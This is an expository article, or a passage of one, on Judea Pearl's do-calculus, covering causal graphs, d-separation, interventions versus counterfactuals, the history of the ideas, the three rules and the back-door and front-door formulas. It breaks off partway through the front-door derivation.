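# Pearl's do-calculus: probabilities after an intervention and counterfactual probabilities

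## Background: probability, causal graphs and structural equations

Judea Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for calculating the effect of an intervention, such as a new drug or a school policy, from non-experimental data. Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the rules in 1995. They apply to expressions of the form P(y | do(x), z), the probability that an outcome Y equals y after someone sets X to x and then observes that Z equals z. This is easy to confuse with the counterfactual probability P(Y_x = y | z), which is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, for individuals whose Z actually equals z.

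Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, uses an example about education to distinguish probabilities after an intervention from counterfactual probabilities. Let X be years of schooling, Z skill and Y salary, and suppose that schooling raises skill and that employers pay for skill alone. If everybody is given x years of schooling, P(y | do(x), z) is the proportion who earn salary y among those who then reach skill level z. P(Y_x = y | z) instead concerns the people who have skill level z today, whatever schooling they had, and is the proportion of them who would earn salary y had they received x years of schooling.

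P(Y_x = y | z) and P(y | do(x), z) describe different groups of people. Some people at skill level z today never went to school. With schooling, their skill would have ended up above z and their pay would have risen too, so they are included in P(Y_x = y | z) but not in P(y | do(x), z). The two expressions can differ only because skill is a post-treatment variable, meaning one that X can affect. If z were year of birth instead of skill, the two expressions would be equal, because schooling does not affect year of birth.

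Notation varies between authors. Some texts write the pair as P_z(Y | x) and P(Y_z | x), exchanging the letters so that z is the value someone sets and x is the evidence. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, write the whole do-expression as a subscript on P. The subscript's position matters because a subscript on P places everything inside the brackets, including the evidence, in the altered world, whereas one on Y places only Y there.

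### Conditional probability

A conditional probability P(y | x) is the share of cases with Y = y among the cases with X = x. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, describe conditioning as filtering a data set and illustrate it with the 2012 US election. Of 132.9 million voters, 51.3 million were under 45, or 39%. After filtering out everyone under 30, 112.4 million voters remain, of whom 30.8 million, or 27%, were under 45. Filtering narrows the set of voters under consideration without changing anyone's age.

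Two variables are independent if filtering on one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds within each group of cases that share a value of the third. For example, a smoke detector's alarm and a nearby fire are dependent, but they may be independent among cases with the same amount of smoke, because the detector responds to a fire only through its smoke.

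### Structural causal models and their graphs

Filtering can't distinguish a cause from a symptom. For that, the analyst needs assumptions about how the data arose, and a structural causal model is a way to write them down. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, it has four parts:

- background variables U, whose causes lie outside the model and which the analyst usually can't observe;
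- observed variables V, such as schooling, skill and salary;
- one function for each observed variable, which gives its value from its direct causes in V and from background factors in U;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the background factors.

The schooling example has three equations: X = f_X(U_X), Z = f_Z(X, U_Z) and Y = f_Y(Z, U_Y). In each equation, the variables on the right determine the one on the left, so salary depends on skill and luck, but skill doesn't depend on salary. The background factors U are the model's only source of randomness. Once they all have values, written u, the equations determine every other variable. A particular u can therefore stand for a particular individual, and P(U) describes how common each kind of individual is.

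The causal graph of a model has a node for each observed variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here X → Z → Y. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. Its ancestors are the variables reached by following arrows backwards from it, and its descendants are those reached by following arrows forwards. So schooling is a parent of skill and an ancestor of salary, and salary is a descendant of both. A two-headed arc, X ↔ Y, marks an unobserved common cause, such as family wealth affecting both schooling and salary. The models considered here contain no loops, meaning that no variable is its own ancestor.

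A graph is easier to specify than the equations because it contains much less information. Most people would agree that sex influences height and that height influences performance in basketball, but nobody could write down the functions. An arrow only allows for an effect, so the strong assumptions in a graph lie in what it omits. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives the example of a diagram of soil fumigation and oat yields. The diagram has no arrow from the eelworms present before treatment to the yield, which means it assumes that those worms affect the oats only through conditions after treatment.

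### d-separation

The shape of a graph can show that certain variables must be independent, whatever the functions are. The test for this is d-separation (the d stands for "directional"), which uses three patterns that can occur along a path. The three examples below come from Pearl and colleagues.

In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C only through B. Conditioning on B blocks the chain, so A then gives no further information about C. For example, a light switch opens or closes a circuit, and the closed circuit lights a bulb, with an occasional fault in either step. The position of the switch helps predict whether the bulb is lit. Among cases where the circuit is closed, it no longer helps, because the bulb responds only to the circuit.

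In a fork, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and violent crime, so the two rise and fall together although neither affects the other. Among days of equal temperature, the association disappears, because conditioning on the middle variable blocks a fork as well.

A collider, A → B ← C, behaves the opposite way, blocking the path between A and C unless we condition on their common effect, B. Suppose a college gives scholarships for unusual musical talent or for very high grades, and that talent and grades are unrelated among all students. Among scholarship holders they are related, because a holder with no musical talent almost certainly has high grades.

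Conditioning on a descendant of a collider opens it too, though more weakly. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. A witness always reports a ring when the bell rings, and also reports one half the time when it doesn't. Given a report of a ring, the chance that the first coin landed heads is 57%. If we also learn that the second coin landed heads, the chance falls back to 50%. Conditioning on the report has made the coins dependent, even though neither influences the other.

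A path is any sequence of connected nodes, regardless of which way the arrows point. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set in every model with that graph. For example, if A → B ← C → D is the only path between A and D, the two are independent when nothing is conditioned on. Conditioning on B alone unblocks the path, but conditioning on both B and C blocks it again, because C is the middle variable of a fork. A two-headed arc counts as a fork whose middle variable can't be conditioned on.

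Conversely, if a set does not d-separate two variables, they are dependent given that set in nearly all models with the graph. The exceptions require exact numerical coincidences, such as two effects that cancel.

### Interventions and potential responses

An intervention do(x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this deletes all the arrows into X. Pearl and colleagues return to the ice cream example in their chapter *The Effects of Interventions*. If someone shuts every ice cream shop, sales fall to zero whatever the temperature, so the association between sales and crime vanishes. Closing the shops doesn't change the temperature, whereas filtering for days with low sales would pick out the cold days, when crime is also low.

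Bareinboim and colleagues give an even simpler example. Somebody rolls two dice, U₁ and U₂, and announces only their sum, X = U₁ + U₂, and their difference, Y = U₁ − U₂. If the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is 0 and P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If the announcer instead decides to report a sum of 2 regardless of the dice, this replaces the equation for X but does not affect the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6, the same as P(Y = 0).

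The assumption that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged is empirical and can fail. Wang and colleagues mention treatments that alter a patient's behaviour or how a clinic records the outcome. Pearl and colleagues note that a drug may work differently when forced on a patient with religious objections than when taken freely. An analyst who suspects such side effects has to include them in the model.

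The same replacement of an equation defines the potential response Y_x(u), the value of Y that solves the altered equations for the individual u. In a two-equation model from Pearl and colleagues, X = U and Y = X + U, so an individual with U = 2 has X = 2 and Y = 4. If X = 1 replaces the equation for X and U stays at 2, Y becomes 3, so Y_{X=1}(2) = 3. Setting Y instead would leave X at 2, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause. The probability of any statement about potential responses is the share of the population for whom it is true. If U equals 1 for half the population, 2 for a third and 3 for a sixth, then the probability that Y_{X=2} = 3 is one half, because this holds only for those with U = 1.

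On its own, P(Y_x = y) is just another way to write P(y | do(x)). The two notations part company when evidence comes in. By convention the do-operator governs everything in its expression, so in P(y | do(x), z) the analyst intervenes first and conditions afterwards:

P(y | do(x), z) = P(y, z | do(x)) / P(z | do(x)) = P(Y_x = y | Z_x = z).

Here Z_x is, for example, the skill a person would have after schooling x. In P(Y_x = y | Z = z), Z has no subscript and is the skill the person actually has. An expression like this, which combines a potential response with facts from the unaltered world or from a different intervention, is a counterfactual probability.

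### Observing, intervening and counterfactuals

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues label seeing, doing and imagining. They illustrate all three with an invented population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Of the resistant people, 95% have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors treat high blood pressure with a drug, which they give to 90% of people who have it and 10% of people who don't. Resistant people who take the drug always survive, while non-resistant people who take it always die of the disease. Without the drug, 70% of resistant people and 30% of the rest survive.

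The observational question is how survival differs between people who took the drug and people who didn't. Survival was 74% among those who took it and 32% among those who didn't, so the drug looks very effective.

What would happen if a health official gave the drug to everyone? The answer to this interventional question is that 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official withheld it from everyone. The drug does harm on average, but it looked good because doctors gave it to people with the symptom, most of whom had resistance.

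The counterfactual question is whether people who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. About 2% of them would have, written P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0) ≈ 0.02. No trial can enrol this group, because its members have already died.

Interventional and counterfactual answers can differ even in a game of pure chance. In an example that Wang and colleagues repeat from an earlier textbook, someone offers a player $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and the player guesses heads and loses. Guessing heads is as good a policy as guessing tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But since this player guessed heads and lost, the coin must have landed tails, and guessing tails would have won $10,000.

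### Identifiability

All of these probabilities can be calculated if every equation is known, but researchers almost never know the equations. They have data and, at best, a graph they're willing to defend. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, data from one level don't determine the answers at higher levels. The missing information has to come from the graph, which is sometimes not enough.

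A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the graph and the available data distributions. Pearl's 1995 definition covered causal effects and data from passive observation, and required every combination of values to have a positive probability. The same idea applies to counterfactual probabilities and to data from experiments. If a quantity isn't identifiable, even an infinite sample would not determine it.

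An effect is not identifiable if two models fit the same graph and produce the same data but give different values for the effect. Suppose the graph contains X → Y and X ↔ Y, and X always equals an unobserved fair coin U. In the first model, Y equals X except for a random error 10% of the time. In the second, Y equals U with the same error rate and does not depend on X. In both models X and Y agree in 90% of cases, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. If the researcher has grounds to delete the two-headed arc, the second model no longer fits the graph, and the effect is 0.9 in every remaining model that produces the same data.

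## From deleted equations to the do-operator, 1943–1994

The practice of representing an intervention by changing one equation began in economics. In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo asked what the coefficients mean in a pair of equations like this:

Y = aX + ε₁

X = bY + ε₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are random disturbances. X and Y affect each other, so the model contains a loop. Haavelmo showed that aX is not the average of Y among cases with that value of X, an argument Pearl (2014) goes through in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and the disturbances are independent and equally variable. In the data, Y then rises on average by 0.8 for each extra unit of X, rather than by a = 0.5, because part of the association comes from Y's effect on X.

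Haavelmo answered that *a* describes an imagined experiment. If a government held X at one value and then held it one unit higher, the average of Y would rise by 0.5. In today's notation, *a* is the rate at which the average of Y after do(x) changes with x.

Haavelmo also gave a procedure for predicting the results of a policy. In his example, the government uses spending and taxes to hold national income at a fixed level. He kept the equations for consumption and private investment and changed only the equation for income, adding a term for government expenditure that takes whatever value keeps income constant. Solving the new system gives consumption under the policy.

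This reading of the equations was still in dispute half a century later. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger argued that aX is the expected value of Y if X were fixed. The statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that it can't be, because aX differs from the average of Y given X. Both quoted Haavelmo. In Pearl's view both were right, because the coefficient describes an intervention and doesn't have to match any feature of the observed distribution.

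Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, simplified the procedure. They deleted the equation for the controlled variable and put its fixed value into the others, an operation later known as "wiping out" the equation. This gives the same consumption as Haavelmo's version, but his also shows how much the government would have to spend. Their broader aim was to determine when a coefficient in a system with loops has a causal meaning. They treated such a system as an approximation to an underlying causal chain, or as a description of the state the chain settles into.

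### Robins and treatments that change over time

James Robins, a physician, reached a similar result by a different route. Richardson and Rotnitzky recount in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2014) that he helped found an occupational health clinic at Yale and testified in workers' compensation cases, where he regularly had to say whether a chemical had more probably than not caused a worker's illness or death. Most biostatisticians at the time insisted that only randomised trials could show causation, but nobody could ethically assign workers to dangerous chemicals.

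The question in those cases was counterfactual, but Robins's 1986 paper was mainly about interventions. It dealt with treatments and exposures that vary over time, such as smoking. Emphysema predicts both death and whether a person goes on smoking, so there is reason to compare people with the same emphysema status. But smoking also causes emphysema, so this comparison hides some of the harm. Robins proved that the standard survival analysis could find an effect of exposure even where exposure affected nobody's survival. The problem remained whether or not the analysis adjusted for emphysema.

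Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate his solution with HIV patients whom doctors may treat at two times. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two treatments, Z the patient's count of CD4 immune cells just before the second, and Y survival. The probability of a complete history is

P(x₁, z, x₂, y) = P(x₁) P(z | x₁) P(x₂ | x₁, z) P(y | x₁, z, x₂).

If someone sets both treatments from outside, their values are no longer random. Robins therefore removed the two treatment factors:

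P(y, z | do(x₁, x₂)) = P(z | x₁) P(y | x₁, z, x₂).

This is the G-computation formula, or G-formula. Summing it over z gives the probability of survival under the treatment plan. The sum weights each CD4 level by how common it is after the first treatment, so it includes any benefit that treatment had through its effect on the count. The last factor compares patients with the same count, which adjusts for doctors having used the count to choose the second treatment.

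The formula assumes that, among patients with the same history so far, treatment is as good as random. A trial can guarantee this even if the chance of the second treatment depends on the first treatment and the count. In an observational study, it holds only if the researchers recorded enough of the factors that both influenced the doctors' choices and predict survival.

Robins wrote in terms of potential responses, without the do-operator or causal graphs. He drew the possible histories as a tree, which has 16 branches for four yes-or-no variables. His notation was unfamiliar, and the paper is hard to read. A major statistical journal first published his work on time-varying treatments in 1992, after many rejections.

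### The truncated product

In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines brought interventions to causal graphs. They point out that an equation relating car weight to deaths in accidents may be true of a population and still be useless for predicting the effect of a law on car weight. Their manipulation theorem gives the distribution after an intervention, including one that changes the conditional probabilities of several variables at once. It lets an analyst state the assumptions as arrows between variables, which are easier to judge than independence claims about potential responses. Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues later traced this theory of interventions to Wold and Strotz.

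The special case of fixing a variable at a single value has several names, including the truncated product and the G-formula. According to the book, the statistician Stephen Fienberg independently conjectured it in a 1991 seminar.

To derive it, take a causal graph without two-headed arcs, so that the background factors of different variables are independent. Each variable then depends on its non-descendants only through its parents, and the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

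P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. The intervention do(x) replaces the equation for X and leaves the others alone, along with the distribution of the background factors. The altered model therefore has a product of the same kind, as Pearl's 2009 survey of causal inference explains. All its factors are the old ones except the factor for X, which becomes 1 for the chosen value and 0 for every other value. So the recipe is to delete P(x | pa_X) from the product and set X = x wherever it appears in the remaining factors. Combinations with any other value of X get probability zero.

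For combinations with X = x, deleting the factor is the same as dividing by it, provided it isn't zero. This allows a direct comparison with ordinary conditioning:

P(v | do(x)) = P(v) / P(x | pa_X)

P(v | x) = P(v) / P(x)

Here v stands for the values of all the observed variables. Conditioning divides the probability of each remaining case by the same number, so the cases keep their relative frequencies. Intervening divides by a number that depends on the values of X's parents, which gives more weight to cases where x was rare given those values.

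An invented example has the graph Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y. Z = 1 means that a field has good soil, X = 1 that the farmer uses fertiliser, and Y = 1 that the harvest is good. Half of all fields have good soil. Farmers fertilise 80% of the fields with good soil and 20% of those with poor soil. The numbers for 1,000 fields are as follows.

| Soil | Fertiliser | Fields as observed | Fields after do(X = 1) | Share with a good harvest |
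|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 400 | 500 | 0.8 |
| Good | No | 100 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Poor | Yes | 100 | 500 | 0.4 |
| Poor | No | 400 | 0 | 0.2 |

Among the 500 fields that farmers chose to fertilise, 320 with good soil and 40 with poor soil have good harvests, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 360/500 = 0.72. To find the result of fertilising every field, we delete the factor P(x | z) from P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z) and add up over the two soils:

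P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60.

For unfertilised fields, the observed probability is (60 + 80)/500 = 0.28, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The observed difference between fertilised and unfertilised fields is 0.44, but the causal difference is 0.20. The remaining 0.24 arises because 80% of the fertilised fields have good soil, compared with 20% of the unfertilised fields.

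### Pearl's notation for actions and evidence

Pearl came to the subject from artificial intelligence, where a program that plans has to predict the results of its own actions. His 1994 conference paper *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* starts from the problem that a probability distribution determines how to revise beliefs after any observation, but not after an action. Seeing a barometer fall is evidence of a storm and forcing the needle down isn't, but conditioning on the reading doesn't distinguish the two cases. Giving each action its own distribution doesn't solve this, because the distributions for action A and action B don't determine the one for doing both. Someone would have to specify every combination in advance.

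In 1976, the philosopher David Lewis had described an alternative to conditioning called imaging. Conditioning removes the states that the evidence excludes and shares their probability among all the remaining states, in proportion to their existing probabilities. Imaging instead moves the probability of each excluded state to the states closest to it. Pearl thought this suited actions better, but it said little about which states count as closest. A structural causal model specifies that the new state has the same background factors as the old one and differs only in X and whatever X affects. For instance, an unfertilised field with poor soil becomes a fertilised field with poor soil.

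Pearl and his student Moisés Goldszmidt used the notation do(X = x) in 1992. Pearl switched to set(X = x) in 1993 and returned to do in 1994. Including the action in a probability expression made it possible to combine actions with observations, as in P(y | do(x), z).

In words, the 1994 paper explains this expression as the chance of outcome y when someone keeps X fixed at x and observes the value z for Z. That wording leaves the order of events open. The paper's equations fix it, because they split the distribution after the intervention in the usual way:

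P(y, z | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

Dividing both sides by P(z | do(x)), which must not be zero, gives P(y | do(x), z) as the ratio defined earlier. The numerator and denominator are both probabilities after the intervention, so the analyst selects the cases with Z = z only after intervening.

The order makes no difference in the example of the fields, because fertiliser doesn't change the soil in the model. It matters when Z is a post-treatment variable. Suppose that 30% of patients currently have a high CD4 count. If all of them received a drug, 60% would have a high count, and 48% would both have a high count and survive. Then P(y | do(x), z) is 0.48/0.60 = 0.80, the survival rate among those with a high count after everyone has received the drug. Dividing by the current 30% would give 1.6, which can't be a probability. These three percentages don't determine the counterfactual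 probability P(Y_x = y | z), which is the survival rate that patients whose count is high now would have if they all received the drug.

Pearl used P(y | do(x), z) to evaluate policies that respond to circumstances. Suppose a policy sets X to g(z) whenever Z = z, and X can't affect Z. The probability of y under the policy is the sum over z of P(y | do(g(z)), z) P(z). If farmers fertilised every field with poor soil and no others, the share of good harvests would be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50. Pearl extended the formula to policies that choose X at random, with probabilities that depend on z.

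### Interventions as added variables

In 1993 Pearl had given another formulation, which doesn't require a new kind of conditioning. It adds a variable F to the graph with an arrow F → X. F can take the value "idle", or a value do(x) for each possible x. If F is idle, X follows its usual probabilities given its parents. If F = do(x), X equals x with certainty, whatever its parents are. The distribution after an intervention is then an ordinary conditional probability in the enlarged model:

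P(v | do(x)) = P′(v | F = do(x)),

where P′ is the distribution of the enlarged model. How likely F is to take each value makes no difference, provided the value in question has some chance of occurring, because the calculation conditions on it.

In the fields example, F = do(1) could stand for a government programme that fertilises every field. Learning that the programme is in force gives no information about the soil, so the chance of good soil stays at 0.5 and the chance of a good harvest is 0.60. If F is idle, learning that a farmer fertilised the field raises the chance of good soil to 0.8 and the chance of a good harvest to 0.72.

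Decision analysts already used influence diagrams, which have a node for each action. Pearl objected that their users had to anticipate every action and assess its consequences separately. For an electrical circuit, they would need a node for every component that someone might replace. With the intervention variable F, the definition of the intervention determines its effect on X, and the effects on everything else follow from the causal graph. The same construction works for any variable, and for several at once. In his 1995 paper, Pearl called this formulation equivalent to deleting equations. The statistician Philip Dawid later based his own approach to causal inference on intervention variables.

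The added variable also makes it possible to use d-separation to find out when seeing and doing give the same answer. X and its parents together d-separate F from all the other variables. So once the values of X and its parents are known, it doesn't matter whether X took its value naturally or by intervention:

P(y | do(x), pa_X) = P(y | x, pa_X).

On good soil, for example, 80% of fertilised fields have good harvests whether the farmer or the government decided to fertilise them.

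Using this equation with observational data requires measurements of the parents of X. If nobody had recorded the soil, the survey of the fields would still show the difference of 0.44, but the truncated product could not be used to calculate the 0.20. The 1994 paper addressed cases in which some parents are unobserved and stated the three rules that Pearl published in the journal *Biometrika* the following year.

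## The three rules of 1995 and how they remove the do-operator

The three rules in Pearl's 1995 paper sometimes let an analyst calculate the effect of X even when some of X's parents are unmeasured. One rule lets the analyst add or drop an observation, another lets them swap an action for an observation or the reverse, and the third lets them add or drop an action. Each change leaves the probability the same as long as the causal graph meets that rule's condition. The analyst starts with P(y | do(x)) and rewrites it step by step. If this removes every do, the effect is identifiable, and the final expression can be computed from observational data.

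Between applications of the rules, the analyst may use ordinary probability. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, list the permitted steps: using the fact that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one, summing over a variable to remove it, and applying the chain rule to convert between a joint probability and a product of conditional ones. These steps leave do(x) unchanged. Like Pearl, Kivva and colleagues assume that every combination of observed values has a positive probability, since otherwise some conditional probabilities would be undefined.

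### The rules

The rules involve four groups of variables that don't overlap. Y is the outcome, X contains the variables already set by intervention, and W is evidence that stays in the expression. Z is the group whose status changes, appearing as evidence in some expressions and as an action in others. X and W may be empty. The do(x) notation below follows *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012). The 1995 paper marked actions with a small check above the letter.

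G is the causal graph, and each letter in its subscript stands for a set of variables. A bar over a letter means that the arrows into those variables are removed, and a bar under a letter means that the arrows out of them are removed.

Rule 1 (adding or deleting an observation):

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in G_X̄, the graph without the arrows into X.

Rule 2 (exchanging an action and an observation):

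P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in G_X̄Z̲, the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows out of Z.

Rule 3 (adding or deleting an action):

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the arrows into X and without the arrows into Z(W). Here Z(W) contains the variables in Z that are not ancestors of any variable in W, judged in G_X̄.

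A two-headed arc at X counts as an arrow into X, so all three rules remove it from the graph. A two-headed arc between Z and another variable stays in the graph for Rule 2 because it isn't an arrow out of Z.

### Why Rules 1 and 2 hold

Rule 1 is d-separation applied after an intervention. Replacing the equations for X gives another structural causal model without loops, whose graph is G_X̄, the original graph with the arrows into X cut. D-separation is valid in every structural causal model without loops, including this one. The proof relies on the correspondence between replacing equations and cutting arrows, which *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

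Consider a trial in which a lottery assigns patients to a drug or to no treatment, but some patients disobey. Z is the assignment, X is whether the patient takes the drug, and Y is recovery. People who worry about their health are more likely to take the drug and more likely to recover, so the graph is Z → X → Y with an arc X ↔ Y. Among patients who took the drug, assignment is related to recovery, because those who took it without being assigned to it are probably worriers. X is a collider on the path Z → X ↔ Y, and conditioning on X opens that path.

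If someone makes every patient take the drug, the arrows into X disappear. The lottery result then gives no information about recovery, and Rule 1 allows the analyst to drop it: P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x)). This step doesn't give a value for P(y | do(x)), and Pearl shows that the effect of X on Y isn't identifiable in this graph.

Rule 2 concerns back-door paths, which are the paths between Z and Y that begin with an arrow into Z. Deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only these paths. If X and W block all of them, only Z's own effect can link Z to Y, so the probability of Y is the same whether someone sets Z to z or merely sees that it equals z. The fertiliser example, in which 80% of fertilised fields with good soil had good harvests whoever made the decision, is a special case. But Rule 2 doesn't require W to include all the parents of Z, or even that they be measured. W may also include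 variables that Z affects.

The proof in Pearl's appendix uses the intervention variable F, with an arrow F → Z. Rule 2 holds if F gives no information about Y once Z, X and W are known. Every path from F to Y goes through Z. If the next arrow on the path points out of Z, Z is the middle of a chain, and conditioning on Z blocks the path. If the next arrow points into Z, Z is a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path there. But the rest of that path is a back-door path from Z to Y, and the condition of Rule 2 guarantees that X and W block it.

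### Rule 3 and the ancestors of the evidence

When there is no evidence W, Rule 3 requires deleting the arrows into Z, which leaves only paths from Z to Y that start with an arrow out of Z. If none of these is open, Z has no effect on Y while X is held fixed, so the analyst can drop do(z). For example, forcing down a barometer's needle doesn't change the chance of a storm.

When the probability is also conditioned on evidence W, knowing that Z has no effect on Y is not enough to remove do(z). In the graph Z ← U → Y, Z → W, let U be air pressure, Z a barometer needle, Y a storm, and W an observer's report of where the needle points. In this example, pressure is low on half of all days, and storms occur on 50% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. The needle always matches the pressure, and the observer reports it correctly 90% of the time. Storms occur on 30% of all days, but on 46%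 of days when the observer reports a low reading.

Suppose someone holds the needle down every day. The report depends only on the needle, which no longer depends on the pressure. A report of a low reading then gives no information about the weather, so P(storm | do(low needle), report of low) is 30%. Deleting the action would give P(storm | report of low), which is 46%, so the action can't be deleted here even though the needle doesn't affect storms.

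This is why Rule 3 cuts only the arrows into action variables that are not ancestors of the evidence. The needle is an ancestor of the report, so the arrow from air pressure to the needle stays in the graph. This leaves the path Z ← U → Y open, so the condition fails and do(z) has to stay. If the rule cut the arrows into every action variable, it would remove this path, and the analyst would wrongly replace 30% with 46%.

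Pearl credits the proof of Rule 3 to David Galles. The proof adds an intervention variable for each member of Z, with an arrow from the new variable to that member. If X and W d-separate these intervention variables from Y, then learning that someone has set Z gives no further information about Y, and the analyst can drop the intervention on Z. The remaining step is to show that the condition of Rule 3 guarantees this d-separation.

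Suppose it didn't. Take the shortest open path from an intervention variable to Y, and let A be the member of Z where it enters. If A is a collider on the path, the path can be open only because A is an ancestor of the evidence, and in that case Rule 3 leaves the arrows into A in place. But the condition of Rule 3 says that no open path joins A and Y once the cuts are made. So the path must use one of the deleted arrows, which points into some other member of Z, called B, that is not an ancestor of the evidence. There are three ways the path might run through B:

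- B is a collider. Then the path is blocked at B, because B has no evidence among its descendants.
- The path continues from B towards Y by an outgoing arrow. Then B's own intervention variable starts a shorter open path to Y, although the path was supposed to be the shortest.
- The path runs from B back towards A by an outgoing arrow. Following the arrows forward leads to a collider, either on the way or at A itself. That collider must have evidence among its descendants, or the path would be blocked. So B is an ancestor of the evidence after all.

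All three are contradictions, so no such path exists.

Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019) give a proof of Rule 3 that is easier to remember in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*. They divide Z into variables that are ancestors of the evidence and variables that aren't. Setting the non-ancestors changes neither the evidence nor the outcome, so we can drop those actions. For the ancestors, Rule 2 turns each action into an observation, and Rule 1 deletes the observation. Rule 3 therefore adds only the fact that a variable affects nothing but its descendants. They also show that a simpler rule can replace Rule 3, one that drops do(z) from P(y | do(x), do(z)) whenever Z has no effect on Y once X is set.

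Rule 1 is redundant because it follows from Rules 2 and 3, as Huang and Valtorta (2006) point out in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. Rules 2 and 3 delete more arrows from the graph than Rule 1 does, and deleting arrows never connects variables that were separated. So whenever the condition of Rule 1 holds, the conditions of Rules 2 and 3 hold as well. An analyst could then use Rule 2 to turn the observation z into an action and Rule 3 to delete the action, though using Rule 1 saves a step. Dawid (2014) also notes the redundancy in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*.

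The conditions are no stricter than necessary. Stephen Fienberg, Clark Glymour and Peter Spirtes observed in their comment on Pearl's paper that if a condition fails, some distribution that fits the graph violates the equation. Pearl left open whether the three rules are enough to derive every identifiable effect, a question that others settled in 2006.

Computers have since checked much of this. In *CausalSmith*, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) describe a library of Lean proofs that includes Rule 2 and the two adjustment formulas below. *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness* (2026) covers versions of all three rules, but only for models with two or three variables.

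### Back-door adjustment

The most common way to estimate an effect from observational data is to compare treated and untreated people who are alike in certain other respects, and then average over the population. The back-door criterion gives the respects in which they have to be alike. A set of variables Z satisfies it for the effect of X on Y if

- Z contains no descendants of X, and
- conditioning on Z leaves no back-door path from X to Y open.

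The effect is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

To derive this from the rules, start with an ordinary sum over z in the world after the intervention:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

X doesn't affect Z, so Rule 3 deletes the action from P(z | do(x)) and leaves P(z). Z blocks the back-door paths from X to Y, so Rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). In the fertiliser example, Z is the soil, and the formula gives the 0.60 found earlier by deleting a factor. This derivation doesn't require Z to contain the parents of X. If farmers chose on their neighbours' advice, and the neighbours judged only by the soil, measuring the soil would still be enough.

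Adjusting for a confounder can open another path between X and Y. In one of Pearl's graphs, a variable C affects both X and Y, so the analyst has to adjust for it. C has two causes, A, which also affects X through D, and B, which also affects Y through E. Adjusting for C blocks the path X ← C → Y but opens X ← D ← A → C ← B → E → Y, on which C is a collider. Adjusting for C alone is therefore not sufficient, but adjusting for C and D, or for C and E, is. The analyst can choose whichever of D and E is cheaper to measure or gives the more precise estimate.

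Statisticians already had a condition, ignorability, that justifies the same formula. It holds when treatment is independent of the potential responses among people with the same Z. The back-door criterion lets an analyst check this condition by tracing paths on a diagram, given the diagram's assumptions.

### The front-door formula

Sometimes no set of measured variables blocks all the back-door paths. Pearl's example is smoking (X) and lung cancer (Y), with an unobserved genotype (U) that might cause both a craving for nicotine and a tendency to cancer. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and researchers have measured the tar (Z). The graph is then X → Z → Y with X ← U → Y.

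The front-door criterion describes this kind of situation. It requires that

- Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y,
- no back-door path from X to Z is open, and
- X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y.

Pearl first derives the effect of smoking on tar, then the effect of tar on cancer, and finally the effect of smoking on cancer.

Task 1 takes one step. After deleting the arrow out of X, the only path between X and Z is X ← U → Y ← Z. It is blocked because Y is a collider, so Rule 2 applies:

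P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x).

For task 2, Rule 2 can't turn do(z) into z immediately, because the back-door path Z ← X ← U → Y is open. Conditioning on X would block it, so Pearl sums over the values of X:

P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x P(y | x, do(z)) P(x | do(z)).

Tar doesn't affect smoking, so Rule 3 reduces P(x | do(z)) to P(x). Given X, the back-door path is blocked, and Rule 2 reduces P(y | x, do(z)) to P(y | x, z). Hence

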